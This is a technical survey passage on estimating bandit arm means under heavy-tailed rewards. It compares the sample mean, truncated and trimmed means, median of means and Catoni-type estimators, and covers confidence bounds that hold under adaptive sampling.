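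No fixed n is therefore large enough for every distribution with a given variance. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, conclude from Catoni's lower bound that no sub-Gaussian guarantee for the sample mean holds for all these distributions when δ is very small.

The Berry–Esseen theorem does give an error at finite n, but it needs a finite third moment ρ = E|X − μ|³. In the form that Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, use, it implies that

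P(μ̂ ≥ μ + η) ≤ P(G ≥ η√n/σ) + ρ/(2σ³√n),

where G is a standard Gaussian variable. The last term does not depend on η, so widening the interval can't reduce it. Since ρ is never smaller than σ³, the term is at least 0.016 when n = 1,000. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes at least 250 billion rewards. For the reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million, ρ/σ³ is about 1,000 and the term is about 16, so the bound says nothing.

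Sharper versions of the theorem use the fact that the approximation error is smaller far from the centre. They still don't reach the error probabilities that bandit proofs need:

- With a bound on ρ/σ³, Devroye and colleagues show that the sample mean has sub-Gaussian deviations as long as δ is well above n^(−1/2)(log n)^(−3/2). That threshold is about 0.0017 for n = 1,000.
- With a bound on the kurtosis, which is E(X − μ)⁴/σ⁴, Catoni's results extend the range down to δ of about 1/n. Below that, the worst-case radius grows like δ^(−1/4), which is slower than Chebyshev's δ^(−1/2) but much faster than √(log(1/δ)).

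A UCB proof typically sets δ = 1/T². An arm's number of pulls n is at most T, so this δ is at most 1/n², which is far below both thresholds once n is large. Assuming a third or fourth moment therefore improves the guarantee for the sample mean at moderate confidence levels, but not at the level the proof needs.

### The step from finite variance to Hoeffding's inequality

A proof goes wrong if it assumes only that each reward has variance at most σ², and then cites Hoeffding's inequality for the claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

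|μ̂ − μ| ≤ σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n).

This mistake is easy to make because many papers write σ² for the variance proxy, so a lemma about sub-Gaussian rewards can look like a lemma about variance. The central limit theorem also gives a radius of this form in the limit. Bernstein's inequality contains the true variance, but it also contains the range. The blog post *A Variance only Deviation Bound* reports that every variant of Bernstein's inequality its author had known depended on the range.

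The textbook chapter *Basic Probability Inequalities for Sums of Independent Random Variables* states that Chebyshev's inequality needs a bounded variance, while an exponential tail bound needs E exp(λX) to be finite for some nonzero λ. Chernoff's method therefore gives no bound on the upper tail for insurance claims with a 1/x³ tail. The method does work for a reward that is 1,000 with probability one in a million, but the proof then has to use v ≈ 36,200 instead of 1.

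Suppose a learner pulls each of 1,000 arms 1,000 times, and every pull pays 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the mistaken proof gives each interval a radius of 0.17 and a probability of at least 0.999 that all the intervals hold together. But with probability 0.63 at least one large reward appears, and the interval of any arm that pays it fails.

A result contradicts Catoni's lower bound if it assumes only a bound on the variance, centres its interval on the ordinary sample mean, and gives a radius that grows only like √(log(1/δ)) as δ shrinks with n fixed. A reader can often spot this mistake from the statement of the result.

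### Three ways to repair the proof

The simplest repair is to assume that the rewards are sub-Gaussian with a known proxy v and replace σ² with v throughout, which leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. For bounded rewards this only makes the constant larger, but the assumption excludes insurance claims and other rewards with polynomial tails. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, consider a variance bound more realistic and easier to verify than a sub-Gaussian condition, because unbounded data may not have all their moments. But even a variance bound has to come from knowledge outside the sample. For the reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million, 1,000 draws are all zero, and so have zero sample variance, 99.9 percent of the time.

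Another option is to keep both the sample mean and the finite-variance assumption, and to accept a polynomial dependence on 1/δ. Jamieson's A/B test, with m pulls of each arm, shows the cost. The difference between the sample means has variance at most 2σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality the learner picks the worse arm with probability at most 2σ²/(mΔ²). The regret is at most

mΔ + TΔ · 2σ²/(mΔ²) = mΔ + 2σ²T/(mΔ).

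The best choice is m = σ√(2T)/Δ, which gives a bound of 2σ√(2T). With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, this is 283 for T = 10,000 and 2,828 for T = 1,000,000. If the rewards are sub-Gaussian with v = 1, the same test has regret bounds of about 75 and 112. Multiplying T by 100 multiplies the finite-variance bound by 10 and the sub-Gaussian bound by about 1.5.

Vakili, Liu and Zhao (2011), in *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, obtain the same √T rate without knowing the gap, the variance or the horizon. Their algorithm explores on a fixed schedule. Under finite variance, it cycles through all the arms in exploration rounds, which occur whenever the number of such rounds so far is below a constant times √t. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest sample mean. By round t each arm has had order √t exploratory pulls, so the probability of choosing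 the wrong arm is at most of order 1/√t. These probabilities sum to order √T over T rounds, the same order as the number of exploration rounds.

The algorithm can also tolerate such large error probabilities because of its schedule. If an unlucky reward makes the best arm look bad, the algorithm keeps sampling that arm and eventually corrects the estimate, whereas a UCB algorithm may stop pulling the arm.

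Vakili and colleagues prove similar rates for other moment assumptions. If the rewards have a finite moment of order p, the regret is of order T^(1/p) for p between 1 and 2, and of order T^(1/(1+p/2)) for p above 2. With a finite fourth moment, the order is the cube root of T, compared with √T for finite variance. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the cube root is 100, while log T is about 14. These figures leave out constants, which matter in practice. In the simulations the paper describes, even the versions of the algorithm with the best possible order often had larger constants than algorithms designed for a specific type of distribution. Because the algorithm keeps the sample mean, it needs only a running average for each arm, so its memory use does not grow with time.

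The same paper also studies a truncated mean, which discards rewards above a suitable threshold before averaging. With this estimator, the scheduled algorithm has logarithmic regret if the learner knows a bound on some moment of order above 1 and a positive lower bound on the gap between the best two arms. If it knows neither, a slightly denser schedule and an adjusted threshold bring the regret as close to logarithmic as desired, although the constants can grow.

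The remaining repair is to replace the sample mean, and it is the only one that achieves a radius of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) assuming only finite variance. The new estimator has to limit the influence of any single reward, which usually introduces a small bias. Median of means averages the rewards within blocks and takes the median of those averages, while Catoni's estimator reduces the weight of extreme rewards. Catoni also found gains on distributions that were not contrived. In simulations with mixtures of two or three Gaussians and 100 to 2,000 rewards, confidence intervals could be more than 25 percent narrower than with the sample mean. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) applies his estimator to contextual bandits, in which the learner receives information about each round before choosing an arm.

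## Estimators that achieve sub-Gaussian deviations under finite variance

An estimator has sub-Gaussian deviations if its error is at most a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The truncated mean, median of means and Catoni's estimator have this property under finite variance, but the sample mean does not. These three estimators differ in their constants, in what the learner must know, and in how much data it must store.

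Unless stated otherwise, the n rewards are independent with variance at most σ², and n is fixed in advance. The running example is again σ = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, for which Chebyshev's inequality gives the sample mean a radius of 31.6.

### The truncated mean

The simplest remedy is to treat any reward that is too far from zero as if it were zero. Bubeck and colleagues set the cut-off for the t-th reward at

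B_t = √(ut/log(1/δ)),

where u is a known bound on the raw second moment E X². The estimate is the sum of the rewards within their cut-offs, divided by n.

Truncation makes the rewards bounded, so Bernstein's inequality applies, but it biases the estimate. With a cut-off B, the bias is at most u/B, because |X| ≤ X²/B whenever |X| > B. A higher cut-off lowers this bound but increases the range term in Bernstein's inequality, which is of order B log(1/δ)/n. The bias bound and the range term balance when B is of order √(un/log(1/δ)), and both are then of order √(u log(1/δ)/n).

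Because the cut-off grows with t, the bias has to be averaged over the rewards:

(1/n) Σ_t u/B_t = (1/n) Σ_t √(u log(1/δ)/t) ≤ 2√(u log(1/δ)/n).

A slightly sharper form of Bernstein's inequality than the one given earlier adds √2 times √(u log(1/δ)/n) for the variance and 1/3 of it for the range. The three coefficients sum to 3.75, which Bubeck and colleagues round up to get the one-sided radius

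4√(u log(1/δ)/n).

If the running example has mean zero, u = 1. The cut-off rises from 0.27 for the first reward to 8.5 for the last, and the radius is 0.47. For the reward that is 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, the truncated mean is always 0, so its error is 0.001.

The weakness of this estimator is that it truncates around zero, so its radius depends on the raw second moment, σ² + μ², rather than the variance. Adding 10 to every reward raises u from 1 to 101 and the radius from 0.47 to 4.7. A bandit algorithm that uses the truncated mean may choose different arms after such a shift, although the gaps are the same. For the insurance claims with a 1/x³ tail, in thousands of dollars, the variance is 0.75 but the raw second moment is 3, so the radius is twice what the variance would give.

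For a fixed δ, the estimate takes little computation, because the learner only compares each new reward with its cut-off and updates one running sum. If δ shrinks over time, the cut-offs for earlier rewards shrink too, so the running sum is no longer enough.

A trimmed mean avoids the problem with shifts by taking its cut-offs from the data. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that splits the sample into two halves of m rewards each. The learner uses one half to set a low and a high cut-off, so that a fraction 16 log(8/δ)/(3m) of that half's rewards lies beyond each. In the other half, the learner replaces any reward beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then takes the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/m).

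This estimate doesn't require σ or u, and it still works if an adversary corrupts some of the rewards. But the constant is large, partly because Lugosi and Mendelson chose a variant that is simple to analyse. In the running example, the estimate trims about 85 of 500 rewards at each end and has a radius of 1.6.

### Median of means

The median-of-means estimator splits the rewards into k blocks of m, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Nemirovsky and Yudin used it in stochastic optimisation in 1983, and Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani used it in 1986 for sampling from large discrete structures.

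The estimator is the sample mean when there is one block, and the sample median when each of the n rewards is its own block. The sample median can be far from the mean when rewards are skewed. In the insurance example, the median claim is $1,260 and the mean is $1,500. The blocks have to be large enough for their averages to centre near the mean, and there have to be enough blocks for the median of those averages to be reliable.

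The proof needs only Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities. A block average has variance at most σ²/m, so Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(|block average − μ| > 2σ/√m) ≤ 1/4.

A block is bad if its average is more than 2σ/√m from μ. If the median is more than 2σ/√m above μ, at least half of the block averages are too, and the same is true below μ. The median is therefore more than 2σ/√m from μ only if at least k/2 blocks are bad.

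The blocks share no rewards, so they are bad independently of one another. The number of bad blocks is at most k/4 on average. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this count whatever the tail of the rewards, because each block contributes either 0 or 1. The probability that the fraction of bad blocks is at least 1/2, and so exceeds its mean by at least 1/4, is at most

exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this at most δ. Since m = n/k, the radius 2σ/√m becomes, apart from rounding,

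σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

Chebyshev's inequality is very weak at small error probabilities, but the median-of-means estimator only uses it to bound each block's failure probability by 1/4. The estimator's own failure probability decays exponentially in the number of blocks, because the median can fail only if at least half of the independent blocks fail together.

In the running example, k = 111 and each block has nine rewards, with one left over. The radius is 2/√9, or about 0.67, compared with 0.66 from the formula without rounding. If a reward of 1,000 appears among 999 zeros, it affects only one block, and the median stays at 0.

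The number of blocks can vary a lot without much effect on the guarantee. Devroye and colleagues use only log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, which is 14 blocks of 71 rewards here. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average is off by more than 2eσ/√71 with probability at most 1/(4e²), or about 0.034. The median is off by that much only if at least seven of the 14 block averages are, which has probability at most 2¹⁴ × (1/(4e²))⁷ = e⁻¹⁴, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The radius, 2eσ/√71, is 0.65 here.

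The learner needs δ to choose the number of blocks. It can compute the estimate without σ, but the confidence radius depends on σ, so a UCB algorithm still has to know a bound on the variance. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the estimate by that constant, and the guarantee depends on the variance rather than the raw second moment. Bubeck and colleagues report that the estimator uses memory of order log(1/δ), roughly one running sum per block, and time of order log log(1/δ) per update.

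The constant √32, about 5.7, comes mostly from the method of proof. When the block averages are nearly Gaussian, the variance of their median is about π/2 times the variance of their mean. Consistent with this, *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) gives a constant of √π, about 1.77, in the limit as both the number and the size of the blocks grow.

Overlapping blocks can reduce the constant to √2. Minsker's earlier version takes the median of the averages over all subsets of a given size. With 1,000 rewards and subsets of nine, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ averages. His later version averages combinations of small blocks, which requires fewer averages and only slightly more than two finite moments, but computing it exactly still takes too much computation. Using a random selection of combinations gives an estimator with the same limiting distribution, but Minsker knows of no sharp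 bound for it at finite n.

### Catoni's estimator

The sample mean is the number y that solves Σ_i (X_i − y) = 0. Each reward affects this equation in proportion to its distance from y, so one extreme reward can dominate all the others. Catoni instead solves

Σ_i ψ(α(X_i − y)) = 0,

where ψ is a non-decreasing influence function and α is a positive scale. The function has to lie between two logarithmic envelopes:

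−log(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ log(1 + x + x²/2).

Near x = 0, both envelopes are close to x, so ordinary rewards count almost as they do in the sample mean. For large x, the upper envelope grows only like 2 log x. The widest choice of ψ follows the upper envelope for positive x and the lower one for negative x, which keeps the estimator closest to the sample mean. The narrowest choice is constant at log 2 for x ≥ 1 and at −log 2 for x ≤ −1.

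The logarithms let Chernoff's method work without a moment generating function for the rewards. The upper envelope gives exp(ψ(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2, and the expectation of the right side involves only the first two moments. Let R(y) be the sum in Catoni's equation. Multiplying over the n independent rewards and using 1 + z ≤ exp(z) gives

E exp(R(y)) ≤ exp(nα(μ − y) + nα²(σ² + (μ − y)²)/2).

Now take y = μ + η for some margin η > 0. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

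R(μ + η) < −nαη + nα²(σ² + η²)/2 + log(1/δ).

If the right side is zero, R(μ + η) is negative. Since R(y) never increases with y and is zero at the estimate, the estimate must be below μ + η. The smallest η for which some α makes the right side zero is

η = σ√(2 log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ))), with α = √(2 log(1/δ)/(n(σ² + η²))).

The lower envelope gives the same bound on the other side, so the two-sided interval holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

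The argument also extends to rewards that depend on earlier ones. Suppose that, given the past, each reward has mean μ and variance at most σ². Then the product of the terms exp(ψ(α(X_i − y))), each divided by its bound, is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value given the past is at most its current value. The Catoni-style confidence sequences of Wang and Ramdas use this property.

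In the running example, the radius is 0.169, compared with 0.166 for sub-Gaussian rewards with v = 1. The scale α is 0.164, so ψ starts to flatten noticeably for rewards about 1/α, or six standard deviations, from the estimate. If one reward is 1,000 and the other 999 are zero, the sample mean is 1, while the estimate is 0.058 with the widest ψ and 0.004 with the narrowest.

Classical robust statistics also uses influence functions, but usually to estimate the centre of a distribution close to a known model. Catoni estimates the mean itself, even when the distribution is skewed, so the distance from the estimate at which his method starts to reduce a reward's influence grows roughly as the square root of the sample size.

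Even at an ordinary two-sided confidence level of 98 percent, Catoni's radius with 100 rewards is less than half the worst-case radius of the sample mean.

The learner has to know δ and σ² to set α. A known upper bound v can replace σ², and the radius then has √v in place of σ. The sample size must also exceed 2 log(1/δ), which means at least 28 rewards at δ = 10⁻⁶. The main drawback is that the learner has to store all the rewards, because every new reward changes both α and y, and the sum of ψ-values can't be updated from a running total. The learner can solve the equation by bisection.

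The table gives the guaranteed radii for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For the truncated mean and Catoni's estimator, δ is the error probability on each side, and for the others it is the total for both sides.

| Estimator | σ = 1, mean 0 | Insurance claims | Needed for the estimate | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 31.6 | $27,400 | Nothing | One sum |
| Truncated mean | 0.47 | $810 | δ and u | One sum, if δ is fixed |
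| Trimmed mean | 1.6 | $1,390 | δ | All rewards |
| Median of means | 0.67 | $580 | δ | About 111 sums |
| Catoni | 0.169 | $146 | δ and σ² | All rewards |

For these claims, the trimmed mean's guaranteed radius is larger than the sample mean's true one-sided radius of about $1,000, while Catoni's radius is about a seventh of it.

### The best constant, with and without σ

No estimator can have a constant below √2 when δ is small. The finite-variance assumption allows Gaussian rewards, and Catoni proved that for these no estimator has a one-sided radius below

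σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. It behaves like √(2 log(1/δ)) as δ shrinks. In the running example, the lower bound is 0.150, so Catoni's 0.169 is within about 12 percent of the best possible radius.

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, reach √2 in the limit without knowing σ. Earlier estimators with this constant required a known variance or a finite fourth moment, which insurance claims with a 1/x³ tail do not have. Their estimator works in three steps:

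1. Compute a median of means κ, using log(1/δ) blocks.
2. Find the α for which Σ_i min(α(X_i − κ)², 1) = (1/3) log(1/δ). Each term is the fraction of reward X_i to discard, so rewards far from κ lose the most weight.
3. Replace the discarded fraction of each reward with κ and take the average.

At δ = 10⁻⁶, the total discarded weight is about 4.6 rewards, whatever the value of n. The factor 1/3 comes from rare 0-or-1 rewards. The number of ones in the sample is then close to a Poisson variable with some mean λ, whose distribution is skewed to the right. Its values with probability above δ lie roughly between

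λ + (1/3) log(1/δ) − √(2λ log(1/δ)) and λ + (1/3) log(1/δ) + √(2λ log(1/δ)).

Subtracting (1/3) log(1/δ) from the observed count centres the error.

The algorithm runs in linear time, and its error is at most σ(1 + o(1))√(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The o(1) term vanishes as both δ and log(1/δ)/n go to zero, but the theorem doesn't give its explicit value at a particular n. Catoni's radius is explicit whenever n > 2 log(1/δ). When σ is unknown, computing an interval is harder than computing an estimate.

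### The exact error exponent

The results so far fix δ and look for the smallest radius. In June 2026, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, solved the reverse problem, which fixes an error margin Δ and looks for the smallest probability of exceeding it. (Here Δ is not the gap between two arms.) They construct an estimator whose error exceeds Δ on either given side with probability at most exp(−nr), where

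r = ½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²).

This holds for every n and every distribution with variance at most σ², and no estimator has a larger exponent. For small margins, r is close to the sub-Gaussian exponent Δ²/(2σ²), but for larger margins it falls below it. If Δ = σ, reaching an error probability of 10⁻⁶ takes 40 rewards, compared with 28 under the sub-Gaussian bound and 56 under Catoni's original bound.

Solving for the margin gives the radius σ√(δ^(−2/n) − 1), which is 0.167 in the running example. This radius is finite even when n is too small for Catoni's formula. With ten rewards and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 3.9σ, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 316σ. Once log(1/δ) is much larger than n, the radius grows like a power of 1/δ, so it is no longer sub-Gaussian. Devroye and colleagues proved that every estimator has this problem when δ is small enough. For any constant L, no estimator achieves sub-Gaussian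 deviations with that constant at δ = exp(1 − 5L²n), even if the variance is known.

Catoni chose his logarithmic envelopes because they made the proof work. Van Parys and Zwart derive their shape. They search over all non-decreasing influence functions, with the scale absorbed into ψ, for the one with the largest exponent r. Chernoff's method requires

E exp(ψ(X − Δ) + r) ≤ 1

for every distribution with mean zero and variance at most σ², together with a mirror-image condition for the other tail. This is a constraint on infinitely many distributions. Lagrangian duality, which converts constraints into prices called multipliers, replaces it with a condition on each real number x:

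exp(ψ(x − Δ) + r) ≤ 1 + λ₁x + λ₂(x² − σ²), with λ₂ ≥ 0.

The right side has expectation at most 1 under every allowed distribution, so the pointwise condition is sufficient. Taking logarithms bounds ψ above by the logarithm of a quadratic, as in Catoni's estimator, and the mirror-image condition gives the lower bound. Catoni's bounds correspond to one choice of the two multipliers, and optimising both multipliers gives the larger exponent.

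The matching lower bound uses two distributions on the points a and −a, where a = √(σ² + Δ²). Their means are Δ and −Δ, and both have variance σ². An estimator that rarely errs by Δ or more can distinguish them, and the best possible test between them has error exponent r. These worst-case rewards are bounded, so the limit on the best estimator does not come from heavy tails. For small margins, also requiring a bound on a higher moment leaves the exponent unchanged to leading order.

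### One estimator for many error probabilities

All the estimators with sub-Gaussian deviations described above depend on δ, which determines the cut-offs of the truncated mean, the number of blocks in median of means, and the scale α in Catoni's estimator. A learner that changes δ therefore gets a different estimate from the same rewards. In a robust UCB algorithm that uses δ = t⁻² in round t, an arm's estimate can change even when the learner has not pulled that arm.

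Devroye and colleagues proved that this dependence is unavoidable if the learner knows only that the variance is finite. Lugosi and Mendelson give a short version of the argument with Poisson rewards, whose variance equals their mean. They compare n rewards of mean 1/n with n rewards of mean c/n, for some large integer c. Given that the n rewards sum to c, the individual rewards have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimator's output does too.

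When the mean is c/n, a total of c is typical, so an estimator that is accurate at a moderate δ must usually return a value near c/n when the total is c. When the mean is 1/n, a total of c has probability 1/(e·c!), and the same estimate is far too high. The standard deviation of a reward is only 1/√n in this case, so sub-Gaussian deviations at a very small δ require an error of that size to have probability at most about exp(−const × c²). For large c, this bound is much smaller than 1/(e·c!), so the same estimator cannot meet both requirements.

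A single estimator can serve a wide range of δ under stronger assumptions. Devroye and colleagues show that any of the following is enough, with a range that extends down to a δ exponentially small in n:

- The learner knows the variance up to a constant factor.
- The rewards are symmetric around their mean.
- Some moment of order above 2 is bounded relative to the variance.

When the variance is known up to a constant factor, the estimator is built from confidence intervals for the mean at δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The procedure starts with the widest interval, which has the smallest δ, and adds narrower ones as long as they all share a point. The estimate is the midpoint of their intersection. For any given δ in the range, the interval at that level and all wider ones contain the mean with high probability. When they do, the interval at level δ contains both the estimate and the mean.

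When the distribution has a finite third moment, Lugosi and Mendelson show that a single median-of-means estimator with a number of blocks proportional to √n achieves sub-Gaussian deviations for every δ down to about exp(−c√n), where the constant c depends on the distribution.

When the variance is known, Catoni suggests a simpler compromise, using α = √(2/(nσ²)) for every δ. The radius then grows like log(1/δ) instead of √(log(1/δ)). In the running example, the radius is 0.34, about twice its value when α is tuned to δ, but still about a hundredth of Chebyshev's.

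### Rewards without a finite variance

If only a moment of order 1 + ε is finite, with ε below 1, no estimator has a radius that shrinks like 1/√n for every such distribution. When E|X − μ|^(1+ε) ≤ M, the best possible radius is of order

M^(1/(1+ε)) · (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

At ε = 1, this is the finite-variance rate. Halving the radius takes 4 times as many rewards when ε = 1, 8 times as many when ε = 1/2, and 2,048 times as many when ε = 0.1.

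Median of means achieves this rate with almost the same proof. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) replaces the variance calculation with the von Bahr–Esseen inequality, which bounds the moment of order 1 + ε of the sum of the errors in a block of m rewards by 2mM. Markov's inequality then shows that a block average is more than

(8M)^(1/(1+ε)) · m^(−ε/(1+ε))

from μ with probability at most 1/4. The argument about the number of bad blocks is unchanged. The learner can compute the estimate without knowing ε or M, although it needs both for the radius.

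Devroye and colleagues derive the lower bound by comparing two cases. The reward equals c with probability p in one and −c with probability p in the other, and is otherwise 0, so the means are pc and −pc. If p is about log(1/(2δ))/n, all n rewards are zero with probability about 2δ. The estimator then returns the same number in both cases, so it is off by at least pc in one of them. Averaging over the two cases, one of them must have an error of at least pc with probability about δ. The largest c the moment bound allows is of order (M/p)^(1/(1+ε)), which makes pc of the order stated above.

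Catoni's approach also extends to this setting, with |x|^(1+ε) in place of x² in the envelopes and a different coefficient. Van Parys and Zwart prove that the best constant this gives is optimal as δ goes to zero. With that constant, the leading term of the confidence radius is 0.26 for M = 1, ε = 1/2, n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, while the median-of-means bound is 1.9. The learner has to know both ε and M to compute the Catoni-type estimate.

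## Sample sizes chosen by the algorithm itself

The bounds so far assume that the learner fixes n, the number of rewards from an arm, in advance. A bandit algorithm uses earlier rewards to choose which arm to pull, so the number of pulls N_i(t) depends on those rewards. A bound that holds at every fixed n can fail at n = N_i(t).

### How a fixed-n bound fails

A concentration bound for a fixed number of rewards still holds when the number is random, provided it is independent of the rewards. Wijewardena (2023), in *Sub-Gaussian Random Variables, Tail Probability Bounds With Random Number of Samples*, proves this by conditioning on the count. Because of independence, conditioning on a count of n doesn't change the distribution of the rewards. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for each n, and averaging over n shows that it fails with probability at most δ overall. This argument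 doesn't work when the count depends on the rewards, because conditioning on the count can then change their distribution.

Wijewardena's counterexample is a learner who keeps pulling one arm until its sample mean exceeds μ by √(2v log(1/δ)/n), and then stops. At any fixed n, an error this large has probability at most δ. But the learner does not stop at a fixed n, and the law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that the wait will end. Let S_n be the sum of the errors X_s − μ over the first n pulls. For independent rewards from one distribution with variance σ², the law states that

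lim sup S_n/(σ√(2n log log n)) = 1 with probability 1.

So S_n/√n repeatedly comes close to σ√(2 log log n), which grows without limit, while the fixed-n bound stays at √(2v log(1/δ)). If σ is positive, the learner therefore stops with probability 1, and the bound does not hold at the time it stops.

The iterated logarithm grows so slowly that, with σ² = v = 1 and δ = 0.05, it overtakes log(1/δ) only after about 485 million pulls. An interval can miss the mean by chance much earlier. For Gaussian rewards, the ordinary 95 percent interval, with radius 1.96σ/√n, misses the mean at least once in the first 100 pulls with probability about 0.37. A robust estimator has the same problem if its guarantee is for one fixed n. Wang and Ramdas monitored Catoni's interval over 800 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom), and the share of runs with at least one miss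 exceeded the nominal 5 percent early on.

A UCB algorithm does something similar to Wijewardena's learner, though it isn't designed to make its own intervals fail. It stops pulling an arm when that arm's average becomes low, so the average is more likely to be too low at the sample counts where the algorithm pauses than at other counts.

### Adaptive averages are biased

This selection also biases the sample mean. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a learner pulls it once, then a second time only if the first reward was 1. The sample mean is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expectation is 3/8, although the true mean is 1/2, because the learner stops after a first reward of 0 but averages a first reward of 1 with another draw.

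*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, under its conditions, this effect biases each arm's sample mean downward. It also confirms the mechanism in simulations, where arms whose averages were far too low at round 100 tended to be pulled less afterwards.

The bias can also be positive. If the same learner stops after a reward of 1 and pulls again after a 0, the expected sample mean is 5/8. Reporting only the better-looking arm also biases the mean upward. If two such arms get one pull each, the higher sample mean is 3/4 on average. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favouring arms with high averages biases a fixed arm's mean downward at a fixed time, while stopping on good results or picking the best-looking arm biases the reported mean upward. The net bias can have either sign. The paper calls the title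 of the 2017 work misleading for practitioners, who often stop adaptively and then report the best-looking arm.

Regret proofs usually don't correct this bias. They use bounds that hold at every sample count simultaneously, so they cover the average at whatever count the learner reaches, even if that average is biased.

### A union bound over every count

The simplest way to get such a bound is to imagine that each arm i has an infinite row of independent rewards Y_{i,1}, Y_{i,2}, …, drawn before the learner starts, and that the learner's n-th pull of the arm reveals Y_{i,n}. The data the learner receives have the same distribution as before. For each fixed n, the average of the first n entries in a row is an ordinary sample mean, and the algorithm only determines how many entries are revealed.

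If the intervals for all n contain μ_i, then so does the interval at N_i(t). With a known horizon T, giving each count an error probability of δ/T is enough. Without a horizon, Wijewardena gives count n the share δ/(n(n+1)). These shares sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the two-sided bound

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ √(2v log(2n(n+1)/δ)/n)

holds for every n. At n = 1,000, v = 1 and δ = 0.05, this radius is 0.187, compared with 0.086 for a single interval at a fixed n.

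The union bound works for any estimator with a fixed-n guarantee, but its cost depends on how that guarantee varies with δ. Under finite variance with σ = 1, Catoni's estimator has a radius of 0.086 at n = 1,000 and 0.190 after the union bound. Chebyshev's radius for the sample mean goes from σ/√(δn) to

σ√((n + 1)/δ),

which grows with n. In the example it is 141, so the average of 1,000 rewards comes with a wider interval than the first reward alone.

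Even for estimators with sub-Gaussian deviations, a union bound over sample counts makes the intervals wider than necessary. The average after 1,001 pulls is almost the same as after 1,000, but the bound adds their failure probabilities and ignores the overlap. Wang and Ramdas compared a union of Catoni intervals, with failure probability δ/(n(n+1)) at count n, to a method that handles all counts jointly. In their example, the lower limit rose above zero after 880 rewards with the union and after 246 with the joint method.

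Grouping the counts into blocks whose lengths grow geometrically, such as 1–2, 3–7 and 8–20, reduces the waste because error probability is assigned once per block instead of once per count. There are only about log n blocks up to count n, so the radius contains log log n instead of the plain union bound's log n. *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes* (2026) describes this doubly logarithmic factor as the standard overhead of a guarantee that holds at any time, and notes that it is unnecessary when the sample budget is fixed or independent of the data. Grouping requires a bound that holds throughout a block, which the inequalities below provide.

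### Martingale differences

The learner can use the past to decide which arm to pull, but it cannot see the next reward before deciding. Let F_{t−1} stand for the history up to round t − 1, that is, all earlier choices and rewards. The growing sequence F_0, F_1, F_2, … is a filtration. For arm i, define

D_t = 1{A_t = i} · (X_t − μ_i).

The learner chooses A_t before X_t is known, so E[D_t | F_{t−1}] = 0. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and its running sum is a martingale. Here the running sum is the arm's total error, N_i(t)(μ̂_i(t) − μ_i). Its expectation is zero however the learner chooses, even though the sample mean μ̂_i(t) is biased. In the coin example, the expected total reward is 3/4 and the expected number of pulls is 3/2, so their ratio is the true mean, 1/2.

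Chernoff's method needs only this conditional structure. The expectation of a product of exponentials splits up one factor at a time: fix the history, bound the expectation of the last factor, then repeat for the one before it. If D_s, given the history, is sub-Gaussian with a fixed proxy v_s, the result is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

P(D_1 + … + D_t ≥ x) ≤ exp(−x²/(2(v_1 + … + v_t))).

Bandit papers therefore state their assumptions conditionally. For example, *Sampling Allocation of LinUCB* (Liu, Tan and Xu, 2026) assumes that the noise is sub-Gaussian given the past and the chosen action.

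Applying the inequality to rounds rather than pulls gives a poor bound. The learner may pull arm i in any round, so each round needs a fixed variance proxy of v, and the total after t rounds is tv even if the arm received few pulls. For an arm with 100 pulls in 10,000 rounds, the radius is ten times √(2v log(1/δ)/100).

Freedman's inequality repairs this for bounded rewards by using the variance that has actually accumulated. Let W_t be the sum of the conditional variances E[D_s² | F_{s−1}] up to round t, and suppose no D_s exceeds c. Then

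P(D_1 + … + D_t ≥ x and W_t ≤ w for some t) ≤ exp(−x²/(2w + 2cx/3)).

For arm i, W_t equals σ_i² N_i(t), because rounds in which the learner pulls another arm add nothing to it. The bound has the same form as Bernstein's inequality, with the number of pulls in place of the number of rounds, and the same weakness that c can be far larger than the standard deviation. *On the Randomized Locality of Matching Problems in Regular Graphs* (2025) uses a simpler version in which each conditional variance is bounded by a constant.

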